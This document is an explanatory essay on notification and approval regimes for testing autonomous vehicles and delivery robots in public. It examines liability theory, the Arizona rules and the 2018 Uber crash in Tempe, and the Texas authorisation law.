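# Notification-only regimes for testing autonomous systems in public spaces

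## Notice, approval and the rules in between

Laws differ on what companies must do before they test autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones, among the public. Under a notification regime, the company tells a public authority about the test and may then go ahead without the authority's approval. Under an approval regime, the company must wait while officials judge its application, which they may refuse on its merits. Many laws fall somewhere between the two, and some places require no filing at all. Lawmakers face the same choice over experimental medical devices and, more recently, over AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks by acting on live websites, accounts and networks.

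The table shows how eight kinds of rule would apply to a start-up's hypothetical plan to run twenty delivery robots on the pavements of a mid-sized city for three months. Each robot is a knee-high, self-steering box on wheels that brings groceries to people's doors. "Stop power" in the last column means the legal ability to suspend a test already under way.

| Rule | What the start-up does first | If the office does nothing | If an official thinks the robots unsafe |
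|---|---|---|---|
| No filing | Nothing | The robots run | General law only, such as traffic rules |
| Notice after the start | Sends a letter within, say, ten days of the first delivery | The robots are already running | Needs a stop power |
| Notice before the start | Sends a letter 30 days ahead | The robots run on the stated date | Needs a stop power |
| Self-certification | Signs a statement that it meets the requirements | The robots run | Must show the statement false, or use a stop power |
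| Non-discretionary authorisation | Sends complete paperwork | The robots wait for the licence | Must issue the licence anyway |
| Tacit approval | Sends the plan and waits a fixed time, say 30 days | The robots run on day 31 | May refuse, but only within the 30 days |
| Waiver | Asks to depart from a rule, such as a ban on vehicles on pavements | The robots wait | May refuse or attach conditions |
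| Full approval | Sends the plan and the safety evidence | The robots wait | May refuse |

A non-discretionary licence makes the company wait but does not let the official refuse a company that meets the conditions. Under tacit approval, which the EU's AI Act uses for some real-world trials, the official can refuse only until a deadline, after which the trial counts as approved. Waivers are common in transport. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in April 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, announced a wider exemption programme for autonomous vehicles that do not fully meet federal standards.

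### Why the name of a rule is a poor guide

US federal administrative law defines "license" to include registrations and even statutory exemptions, as Biber and Ruhl (2016) note in *The Permit Power Revisited*. They use a stricter test for a permit, regardless of its name. Among other things, the test requires that the agency have discretion, so a licence that officials must issue once the form is complete does not qualify. Some "general permits" require neither an application nor a notice, and Biber and Ruhl regard these as more or less equivalent to exemptions.

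Washington State's law on pavement delivery robots covers devices that weigh under 120 pounds and travel at six miles an hour or less. The company files a form with the state's Department of Licensing and pays $50 per robot (Association of Washington Cities, 2019). The Washington State Department of Licensing's form is a self-certification, so a robot can be on file without anyone at the department having examined it. The company answers yes or no to questions such as whether it has the required insurance, lists the past year's incidents and traffic infractions, and signs under penalty of perjury.

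Cities can add their own requirements to the state's. The City of Kirkland's *Chapter 19.29* requires the state form as part of an application that also includes a sworn affidavit, a list of the robots' identifying numbers and proof of cyber security measures. City staff also verify that the places where routes begin and end comply with the zoning code. The City of Auburn focuses more on notification. Operators there must write to the state's Department of Services for the Blind at least once a year, and must also either write to residents and property owners in the area or hold public events. A robot company that self-certifies in Washington may therefore still face something close to a permit, depending on the city where it starts.

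### Six questions

The same six questions, put to every case, get past the label.

1. Who must file, if anyone? Permission alone does not settle this. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* gives delivery robots a pedestrian's rights and duties on the pavement, and a law of that kind can come with a filing duty or without one.
2. When? In Maryland, robot operators must give counties and municipalities at least 30 days' notice before they begin, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*. Washington's form is due before the start and every year after it.
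3. With what content? This can be a name and an address, a row of ticked boxes, or a safety case with test data. Maryland's operators also submit emergency response plans, which the state posts online for local emergency agencies.
4. Who checks it? Under self-certification, nobody does before the start.
5. What must the company report later? The Washington State Legislature gave robot companies 48 hours to tell local police about any injury, or any property damage above a set threshold.
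6. Who can stop the test, on what grounds, and how fast?

A landlord can sometimes stop a test without a regulator. Axios (2021) reported in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* that the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one had partly blocked a kerb ramp. The university could act as landlord, but on a city street someone would need a legal power to stop a test.

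### The argument for letting tests begin

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is a prominent defender of light regulation. Thierer and Hagemann (2015), in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*, define "permissionless innovation" as the idea that the law should allow experiments with new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention poses a serious and immediate threat. Other problems can be dealt with when they appear. The argument is that people find safer ways of doing things by trying, and sometimes by failing, so requiring proof of safety in advance also holds back inventions that would have reduced existing dangers. This is a weighty point for cars, since crashes on American roads kill about 40,000 people a year with humans driving.

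Cost matters too. In his *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Thierer made the same case for AI, contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" policy with America's "try-first" one, and quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". Biber and Ruhl, who do not oppose permits, agree about how this happens. Much of the cost of a permit is fixed, because a firm has to work out which permits it needs and collect the information whether it has twenty robots or twenty thousand. An incumbent that has already done this can renew cheaply. The legal scholar Richard Epstein went much further and called regulatory permitting a "racket" for administrative abuses. In the longer original version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree that the power is ripe for abuse but reject most of the rest of his argument as caricature.

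The start-up also knows more about the risks of a test than the official does, because it has the logs of every near miss and the official has only its application. An authority with so little information can refuse a safe test or approve a dangerous one. The economist Steven Shavell treats this lack of information as the central weakness of regulation in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*.

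To protect pedestrians, Thierer and Hagemann rely largely on the tort system, under which people who cause harm have to compensate their victims. They expect the courts to adapt to driverless cars as cases arrive. Much of the argument for notice therefore depends on whether lawsuits, or the fear of them, make developers careful enough.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is better: the difference in knowledge between the authority and the private parties, the possibility that a party could not pay in full for the harm it does, the chance that it would never face a suit, and administrative costs. The difference in knowledge often favours liability for new technology, for the reason just given. Administrative costs also favour liability in part,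 because courts spend money only after somebody is hurt, while an approval office reads every application. Lawsuits are still expensive, however, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more in costs for each dollar a victim receives.

The problems come from the other two conditions. In Shavell's basic model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total x + p(x)h. A company that must always pay for the harm has that same total as its expected cost, so it chooses the right amount of care without an official telling it to.

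Suppose the robot start-up has $2 million in assets, and one of its robots could do $10 million of harm by knocking a cyclist into traffic. A better sensor costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of that accident during the trial from 1% to 0.5%. The sensor saves $50,000 in expected harm, so the start-up ought to buy it. But the start-up can never lose more than $2 million, so the sensor saves it only $10,000 in expected losses, and it doesn't buy the sensor.

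Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell lists safety regulation and minimum asset requirements for participants among the remedies. Washington's robot companies have to certify that they are insured. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and prices the policy to match. If the insurer cannot see this, full cover removes much of the reason to be careful. The insurer may know little more than the regulator does about a prototype with no accident history.

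The problem is worse when injurers can escape suit. If only a share q of victims identify the injurer and sue, damages have to rise to h/q for the expected payment to equal the harm, h. If one victim in four sues, the start-up's $10 million accident requires a $40 million judgment against a company that has $2 million. A pedestrian usually knows which robot hit her, but someone whose account an AI agent has damaged may never find out what did it.

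Liability law also does little to limit the size of a trial. Strict liability, under which the injurer always pays, is rare. Under the usual rule, negligence, a company that has taken due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so liability gives it no reason to keep the number of robots down. Courts judge how carefully a company acted but seldom how much of the activity it undertook, so a cap on the size of a trial normally has to come from a regulator.

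None of this addresses consent. A customer who knows that a product is risky can refuse it or pay less, and Shavell notes that when customers are well informed, the market does much of what liability would otherwise do. Passers-by have neither option. The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had not agreed to the test. A letter to residents, as in Auburn, is a courtesy, but they still have to use the pavement.

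Lawsuits and regulators also depend on somebody hearing about the harm. NHTSA says that before its 2021 reporting order, its timely information on crashes was limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers. The same problem now arises with AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code packages, and attributes this partly to uncertainty about how far the EU's reporting duty reaches. Such failures to report weaken Thierer's position more than he acknowledges. His exception for serious threats requires somebody to make a compelling case, and without filings or reports nobody outside the company has the material to make one. On its own, that gap calls for a duty to report, but it does not show that an official should have to approve a test first.

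Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. People still disagree about how much to rely on each, including for AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three authors who wanted tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived.

### One permit for everybody, or one each

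Biber and Ruhl compare permits by what the agency has to do. For a specific permit, the agency studies the details of one applicant's project and negotiates terms. For a general permit, it studies a whole class of activity once and then lets anyone who fits the description proceed. Under some general permits, a company announces its project in a "notice of intent" and goes ahead unless the agency moves to halt it. This is the established arrangement closest to a notification regime.

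In Biber and Ruhl's scheme, the choice of permit depends on how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies from one instance to the next. They recommend a general permit when both are low, individual review of each project when both are high, and something intermediate in mixed cases. An agency can then adjust the choice, for example to spare small firms the fixed costs, but Biber and Ruhl warn against moving towards a general permit for a single reason, especially political resistance.

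The delivery robots are light and slow, so the harm is modest, but conditions on a campus path differ from those on the pavement outside a busy station. That suggests requiring notice plus some check on location, which is roughly what Kirkland does. The Washington State Department of Licensing also runs a self-certification programme for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, so the state relies on the company's own certification for both a 120-pound robot and a car. It is hard to derive that result from the harm-and-variance scheme.

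A deeper problem with using the general permit as a model for prototypes is that its light paperwork normally relies on findings the agency made about the activity beforehand. A notification regime for a new technology may have the light paperwork without the prior study. Often no such study is possible, since the test is meant to find out how much harm the technology does and how much that harm varies. Defenders of notice can reply that early tests are small and closely watched, which keeps the harm low whatever the technology. That reply is fair if the notice commits the company to staying small. It also depends on an effective power to stop the tests, because revoking a general permit outright may take a full rulemaking, with public notice and comment.

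### Terms from the road

Much of the vocabulary comes from self-driving cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a prototype counts as an ADS if its makers intend the mature version to be one, even if the prototype does not work yet.

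An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, for which its developers designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. During tests, a safety driver often sits in the car, watches the road and takes over when needed. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

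When the ADS fails or leaves its domain, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state such as a controlled stop. How safe that state must be is disputed. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), imagined a car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer, cannot tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear, and stops in a live lane. Smith would count this as a failure, even if it was the best that system could do, because an otherwise drivable car ought to have reached the shoulder. If whatever state the system manages to reach counts as a minimal risk condition, every system that can stop will meet the standard. A company's report that its car "achieved a minimal risk condition" may therefore not show that the car stopped somewhere safe.

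Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts incidents, such as miles, flight hours, patients or tasks. Without it, one cannot calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes. Even with it, a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Thierer and Hagemann cite more than 700,000 crash-free miles for Google's driverless cars as of April 2014. By a standard rule of thumb, zero events in n miles is still compatible with a true rate as high as 3/n, here about one crash every 230,000 miles. American drivers cover about 80 million miles for each road death, so 700,000 miles was almost no evidence about whether the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

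## Arizona: testing without notice and the 2018 Uber crash

For several years, Arizona did not require any filings for self-driving test cars with a person inside. One of those cars, operated by Uber, killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018. Federal investigators then examined the company's software logs, in-car video and staff records, which make it possible to compare what Uber knew about its tests with what the state knew.

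### Two executive orders

Two bills on self-driving cars failed in the Arizona legislature, in 2012 and 2013, according to Abruzzo's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, a set of slides from the state's transport department. Governor Doug Ducey then issued Executive Order 2015-09 in August 2015. The main source on how the order worked is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Companies could test cars with or without anybody inside. The order's only condition on the automated driving was that somebody, inside or outside the vehicle, should direct it if necessary. The order did not tell the transport department to ask for applications.

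State agencies also had a duty to support testing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, and the state formed a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. The committee's job was largely promotional. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) described it as creating "the most supportive environment possible while also promoting public safety". The department issued the statement when Uber moved test cars to the state, and used it to tell other developers that there were "no special permits or licensing required".

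Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018. His chief of staff, Kirk Adams, explained in Fronteras Desk's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles* that only one or two companies had been very active in 2015 and that many more had since been in touch. Under the new order, a company with a person in the vehicle only had to follow existing federal and state law. A company with nobody in the vehicle also had to send the transport department a written statement acknowledging that its vehicles met federal safety standards or held an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The NTSB points out that the department had no process for checking these claims, so the statement was a self-certification.

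According to the NTSB, the statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, which would make it a notice after the fact. The actual deadline may have been earlier. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), which later wrote much of the order into statute, allows 60 days only for operations that were already on the road, and only for submitting a plan that tells police how to deal with the vehicles. New operations must submit that plan before they begin.

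The deadline did not affect Uber. The order required notice only for tests with nobody in the vehicle, in effect treating a human in the driving seat as enough of a safeguard that the state did not need to be notified. Uber always had at least one operator in the car, so it filed nothing under either order and broke no filing rule.

### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group kept 40 Volvo XC90 cars in Tempe and had 254 operators for them. Its automated driving system ran only on routes the company had already mapped. On the night of the crash, the car that crashed was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no pedestrian crossing.

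The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The log records how the software classified her after that.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
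| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a classification held briefly, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. It never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also not included crossing the road away from a marked crossing among the goals for pedestrians, although its operators encountered people doing this and its training course prepared them for it.

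The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a feature Uber called action suppression. For one second the system held back the brakes while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to step in. Uber had added the pause because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After it ended, the system would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

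Removing the pause alone might not have saved her. Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach the hardest braking the software allowed. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Most of the available time had passed before the pause began, during the four seconds when the software kept losing track of her direction.

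The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could recognise pedestrians, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, ran a real XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

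Phone records show that a television programme was streaming to the operator's phone for the whole trip. Video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

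Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note anything odd on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The crash happened about five months later. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

### What Uber knew and the state did not

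Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and two more were acts of vandalism by a passer-by. In the other two, the Uber car hit something, once a bent bollard in a cycle lane and once a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. The list covers all of Uber's test sites, not just those in Arizona, and a crash rate can't be calculated from it without the miles driven.

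Even so, the list would have given a state official something to ask about. In 25 of the 37 cases, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The other drivers may simply have been following too closely, or the Uber cars may have been braking unexpectedly. Unexpected braking would bear directly on action suppression, which was meant to stop needless hard braking. The NTSB does not draw this connection, and the records may not support it, but neither order gave state officials a reason to look into it.

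Footage from the inward-facing cameras had also shown Uber that operators were breaking its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Supervisors usually watched the video only after somebody had reported a problem, so 18 is probably an undercount. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a performance award. Uber's testing unit had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety.

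Arizona had no rule requiring Uber to report that it had gone from two operators in each car to one, that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled during self-driving, or that its software made no allowance for people crossing mid-block.

### Would a review have prevented the crash?

The NTSB concluded that Arizona's insufficient oversight had contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate each application. Such a review could have helped in this case, because an expert who asked what would happen if the operator looked away would have quickly learned that the automatic braking, the obvious backup, was disabled.

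Uber was also able to fix these faults, and did so within nine months once the crash gave it reason to look for them. When its cars returned to the road in December 2018, after an internal and an outside review, their radars used a different frequency and the Volvo's own emergency braking stayed active. The software no longer used action suppression, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and kept an object's movement history when its classification changed. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

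There are good reasons to doubt that a review before testing began would have found Uber's failings. On paper its programme looked respectable, with a three-week training course that included motorised dummies stepping into the road, a phone ban punishable by dismissal, and a camera pointed at every operator. Uber was not doing what its documents described, and a permit application would have consisted of such documents. Uber was also testing in San Francisco at the time, and California already required a permit.

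Timing is the other difficulty. An official who approved the programme when Uber arrived in Arizona would have approved it with two people in each car, but Uber switched to one operator the following autumn. Unless the permit required Uber to report the change and wait for an answer, the approval would have gone out of date without anyone at the state noticing.

So a one-off approval would probably not have prevented the crash, unless the reviewers had noticed the disabled brakes and rejected Uber's technical explanation for them. A duty to report incidents and changes in staffing and software, with someone competent reading the reports, would have had a much better chance, and it can accompany either a notice or a permit. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement, and most of the facts that made it predictable came to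 light only after testing had begun.

### One company suspended, the rules unchanged

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere on 19 March, the day after the crash. The state did not use its power to stop the tests until 26 March, eight days after the crash, when Ducey told the transport department to suspend the company's testing in Arizona. Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. It later resumed road tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after Pennsylvania officials had reviewed its application.

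The suspension applied only to Uber. A third executive order, in October 2018, set up an Institute for Automated Mobility to do research and help the state develop policy, but put no new conditions on testing. Biesty (2018), presenting the transport department's view that November, listed "Utilized the authorities we already had" among the lessons learned. A year later, the NTSB found that Arizona had not changed its testing requirements and that any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

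The NTSB made two recommendations to Arizona, one for the application and one for the expert group. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to adopt the same measures, and it asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety reports compulsory and evaluate them. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* appears to give closing dates only for the recommendation to the association, in 2020, and for one to Uber's testing unit, in 2024, so those to Arizona and NHTSA are apparently still open.

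### The case for light rules

Ducey justified the 2018 order by saying that Arizona's policies had to adapt "to remain competitive in today's economy", according to Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*. The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group that favours the state's approach, counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate in Arizona.

The other reason is safety. Abruzzo cites 1,307 road deaths in Arizona in 2023 and a federal finding that driver actions contribute to 94% of crashes. The implied argument is Thierer's, that delay leads to deaths. The 94% figure is weak support because it measures how often a driver did something wrong, not how many of those crashes a machine would avoid or what new ones it would cause. The Tempe crash would count towards the 94%, because the NTSB's probable cause was a driver who was not watching the road.

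A better argument for Arizona's approach comes from the NTSB itself, which conceded that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules improved safety, and that California's and Pennsylvania's rules might not be the best approach. So in 2019 the NTSB was asking Arizona to adopt a system based on one very bad case and some sensible reasoning. That seems to me enough to justify a duty to report crashes and changes, which takes little effort, but it is a weaker basis for requiring full approval.

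### The 2021 law and what has happened since

The legislature put the governor's approach into statute in 2021, by 59 votes to none in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. The statute still requires no filing from a company with a licensed driver aboard its vehicle. A company with nobody aboard must file the written statement and the police plan, and if it files neither, the transport department can immediately order it off the road.

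Stopping a company whose paperwork is in order is much slower. The department needs evidence that a vehicle is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. It must ask the owner for information, consider the answer, and then send a notice of intent to suspend the vehicle's registration. The owner can respond by certifying that it has fixed the problem. If the department suspends the registration because the certificate is late or untrue, it must lift the suspension once the owner submits the required certificate. Apart from missing paperwork and a separate regime for commercial vehicles, the Arizona Legislature made this the department's only way to restrict a self-driving vehicle on safety grounds.

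The department would probably struggle to repeat the Uber suspension under this procedure, because the NTSB found nothing mechanically wrong with the Volvo. The department could argue that software is part of a vehicle's mechanical condition, since the statute mentions adjustments to the ADS and "operational measures" as possible fixes. A company could dispute this, and it has a right to a hearing and then to judicial review. The statute also bars cities from imposing any requirement on self-driving vehicles, so an Arizona city could not regulate cars as Kirkland regulates delivery robots.

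The Arizona Department of Transportation has an online form for tests with a safety driver, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, although the statute does not require the form. On it, the company affirms that its vehicles comply with federal and state requirements and can obey traffic law, and that only trained people will operate them. The department promises to contact the company within 24 to 48 hours. ABC15 reported Tesla's self-certification of 19 September 2025 under the headline *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025). "Approval" suggests that the department assessed the vehicles' safety, but the form gives it very little information for doing so.

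Uber could have certified most items on that form in good faith in March 2018. Its operators had training, and the NTSB found that switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because no standard required the braking. The ability to obey traffic law would have been the doubtful item, because Arizona drivers must take due care to avoid pedestrians anywhere on the road and Uber's software had no provision for people crossing mid-block. The form has no question that would have revealed this gap, and none about how many people are in the car or who checks that they are watching.

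In the same slides, which date from September 2025, seven and a half years after the crash, Abruzzo called metrics for data collection "vital" and listed "Possible codification of reporting requirements in Arizona" under future plans.

The Arizona Legislature's *SB 1417* (2026), introduced in January 2026, went much further. It would have required the department to approve where and under what conditions each company's vehicles operated, including vehicles with a safety driver. Driverless operators would have filed quarterly reports of miles, collisions and near misses, so officials could have compared incidents with miles driven. The bill defined a near miss as hard braking to avoid a vulnerable road user or a motorcycle, or a gap of less than two seconds between two road users passing the same point. It also provided for independent audits and fines of up to $25,000 a day.

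The bill required quarterly reports only for vehicles with no driver, so a programme like Uber's in Tempe would have needed approval to start but would not have had to report its incidents every quarter. It also kept the "safe mechanical condition" test for suspensions.

The Senate gave SB 1417 a second reading on 28 January, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1417* (2026), shows no votes after that. The Intermodal Association of North America (2026), a freight trade body that follows state legislation, lists other unfinished Arizona bills as having died when the session adjourned on 13 June. SB 1417 almost certainly died too, which leaves the 2021 rules in place.

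## Texas: from no filing to a licence the state must grant

Texas gave companies more freedom than Arizona did. A 2017 law let them run cars with nobody inside on public roads without telling the state, and barred state agencies and cities from adding their own rules. Since 28 May 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods commercially in driverless vehicles has needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), which must grant one to any company that completes the form. A company testing with a human driver still files nothing.

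### The 2017 law

Senate Bill 2205 allowed automated vehicles on Texas highways with or without a human operator, according to *Current Texas laws*, a list from the state's transport department. The vehicles had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal safety standards, and have registration and insurance. No official checked any of this before a vehicle went on the road. Owners could tell the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles that a vehicle was automated but did not have to.

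The law also stopped state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on automated vehicles, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), which quotes or paraphrases the passages that the 2025 law deleted. Cities were under the same ban, and still are, so Austin could not require an application or a check on routes. The City of Austin instead publishes a list of "known" operators and the phase each has reached, with Waymo and Tesla deployed and companies such as Zoox testing. The list may be incomplete, because nothing obliges a company that tests with drivers to tell the city.

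A 2021 law, House Bill 3026, exempted vehicles that only a computer can drive from state equipment rules that serve a human driver. These vehicles also automatically pass the matching parts of a safety inspection. The law removed a state-level obstacle to cars without steering wheels, five years before Tesla put some in Austin.

### What a company now has to file

Senate Bill 2807 passed in 2025. Its sponsor's statement of intent describes the bill as narrow and never mentions driverless vehicles, although they take up most of the bill's text. The sponsor wrote that trucking firms were reluctant to fit safety devices such as automatic braking for independent contractors, because that much supervision might turn the contractors into employees. A related House bill, described in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, had similar provisions on who counts as a driverless vehicle's operator.

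The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state could not enforce it until 28 May 2026, 90 days after its final rules. TxDMV invited companies to apply from April so that those already operating would not have to stop (*Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

An applicant gives its contact details, describes its vehicles and acknowledges that they meet six conditions. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists these conditions: the vehicles can obey Texas traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, have a recording device, comply with federal law, are titled and registered in Texas, and are insured. Only the minimal risk condition is new since 2017. It is also the most open to interpretation, as the dispute over cars that stop in live lanes shows.

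Finally, the applicant certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police, a plan telling firefighters, police and ambulance crews how to deal with the vehicle. The statute doesn't require anyone to judge whether the plan would work. DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 of these plans from 16 companies.

TxDMV checks that the application is complete and must then approve it. Clint Thompson, who runs the department's motor carrier division, told a new advisory committee in June that companies have "no requirement to submit any documents" and that the department "did not want to get in the way of business" (transcript of TxDMV's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Advisory Committee Board Meeting*, 2026). The authorisation has no fee and never expires, though the company must report material changes to its statements within 30 days. Operating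 without an authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

Tesla's application shows how little discretion this leaves an official. The law covers vehicles that can operate at Level 4 or above on SAE International's scale. At Level 4, the system drives itself within set conditions, whereas at Level 2 a human has to supervise all the time. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Tesla had previously told regulators that most of its cars were Level 2, and that it has not explained how it decided that its Texas fleet is Level 4. An official who questioned that classification would still have had to approve a complete form.

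The duty to apply covers only vehicles that transport passengers or property "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" without a human driver. It does not cover test cars with safety drivers, so Uber's Tempe programme could run in Texas today without filing anything. As worded, it also does not cover an empty driverless car on a test run, because the car carries neither passengers nor goods, although a cautious company might apply anyway.

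### How Texas can stop a vehicle

TxDMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date, and must lift the suspension promptly once the missing document arrives. Dealing with dangerous driving takes much longer. The department must determine that a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition" and that its operation endangers the public, which the law defines as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Serious bodily injury means death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function. According to TxDMV's information sheet for police officers, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department "may only act" in such cases.

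The procedure then has several stages, each with its own deadline. The table shows these stages for a company that contests everything and uses all the time it has. The law allows a "reasonable period" to correct the fault, assumed here to be 14 days.

| Day | What happens | May the vehicle run? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TxDMV sends a notice of intent with its evidence and the penalty it plans | Yes |
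| 14 | The company has not corrected the fault, and TxDMV issues its decision | Yes |
| 24 | Last day for the company to ask TxDMV for a review | Yes |
| 34 | Last day for TxDMV to finish the review, and the suspension begins | No |
| 44 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing | No |
| 54 | Last day for TxDMV to send that request to the state's hearings office | No |
| 94 | If no hearing has taken place, the suspension ends automatically | Yes |

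The company avoids suspension if, by day 14, it corrects the fault and certifies the correction, with an explanation of what it changed. A false certificate would not protect it, because the law requires the correction as well as the certificate, but TxDMV would have to find out that the certificate was false.

The last deadline is unclear. In the Senate Research Center's analysis, the 60 days run from the department's final determination on day 34, so the deadline in this example is day 94. On TxDMV's programme page, they run from the department's request for a hearing, which makes it day 114. If the hearing took place on day 100, the department would think the suspension still stood, but the company could argue that it had ended on day 94.

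Arizona's governor suspended Uber eight days after the Tempe crash. In Texas the period in the table starts only once the department has collected its evidence, and the vehicle may keep running for up to 34 days after that. Without the delay, a mistaken complaint could idle hundreds of cars. A short emergency suspension followed by a quick hearing would also address that risk, but the law doesn't provide for one. The procedure in the table is the department's only way to restrict an authorised vehicle on safety grounds, though police can still ticket the authorisation holder for traffic offences.

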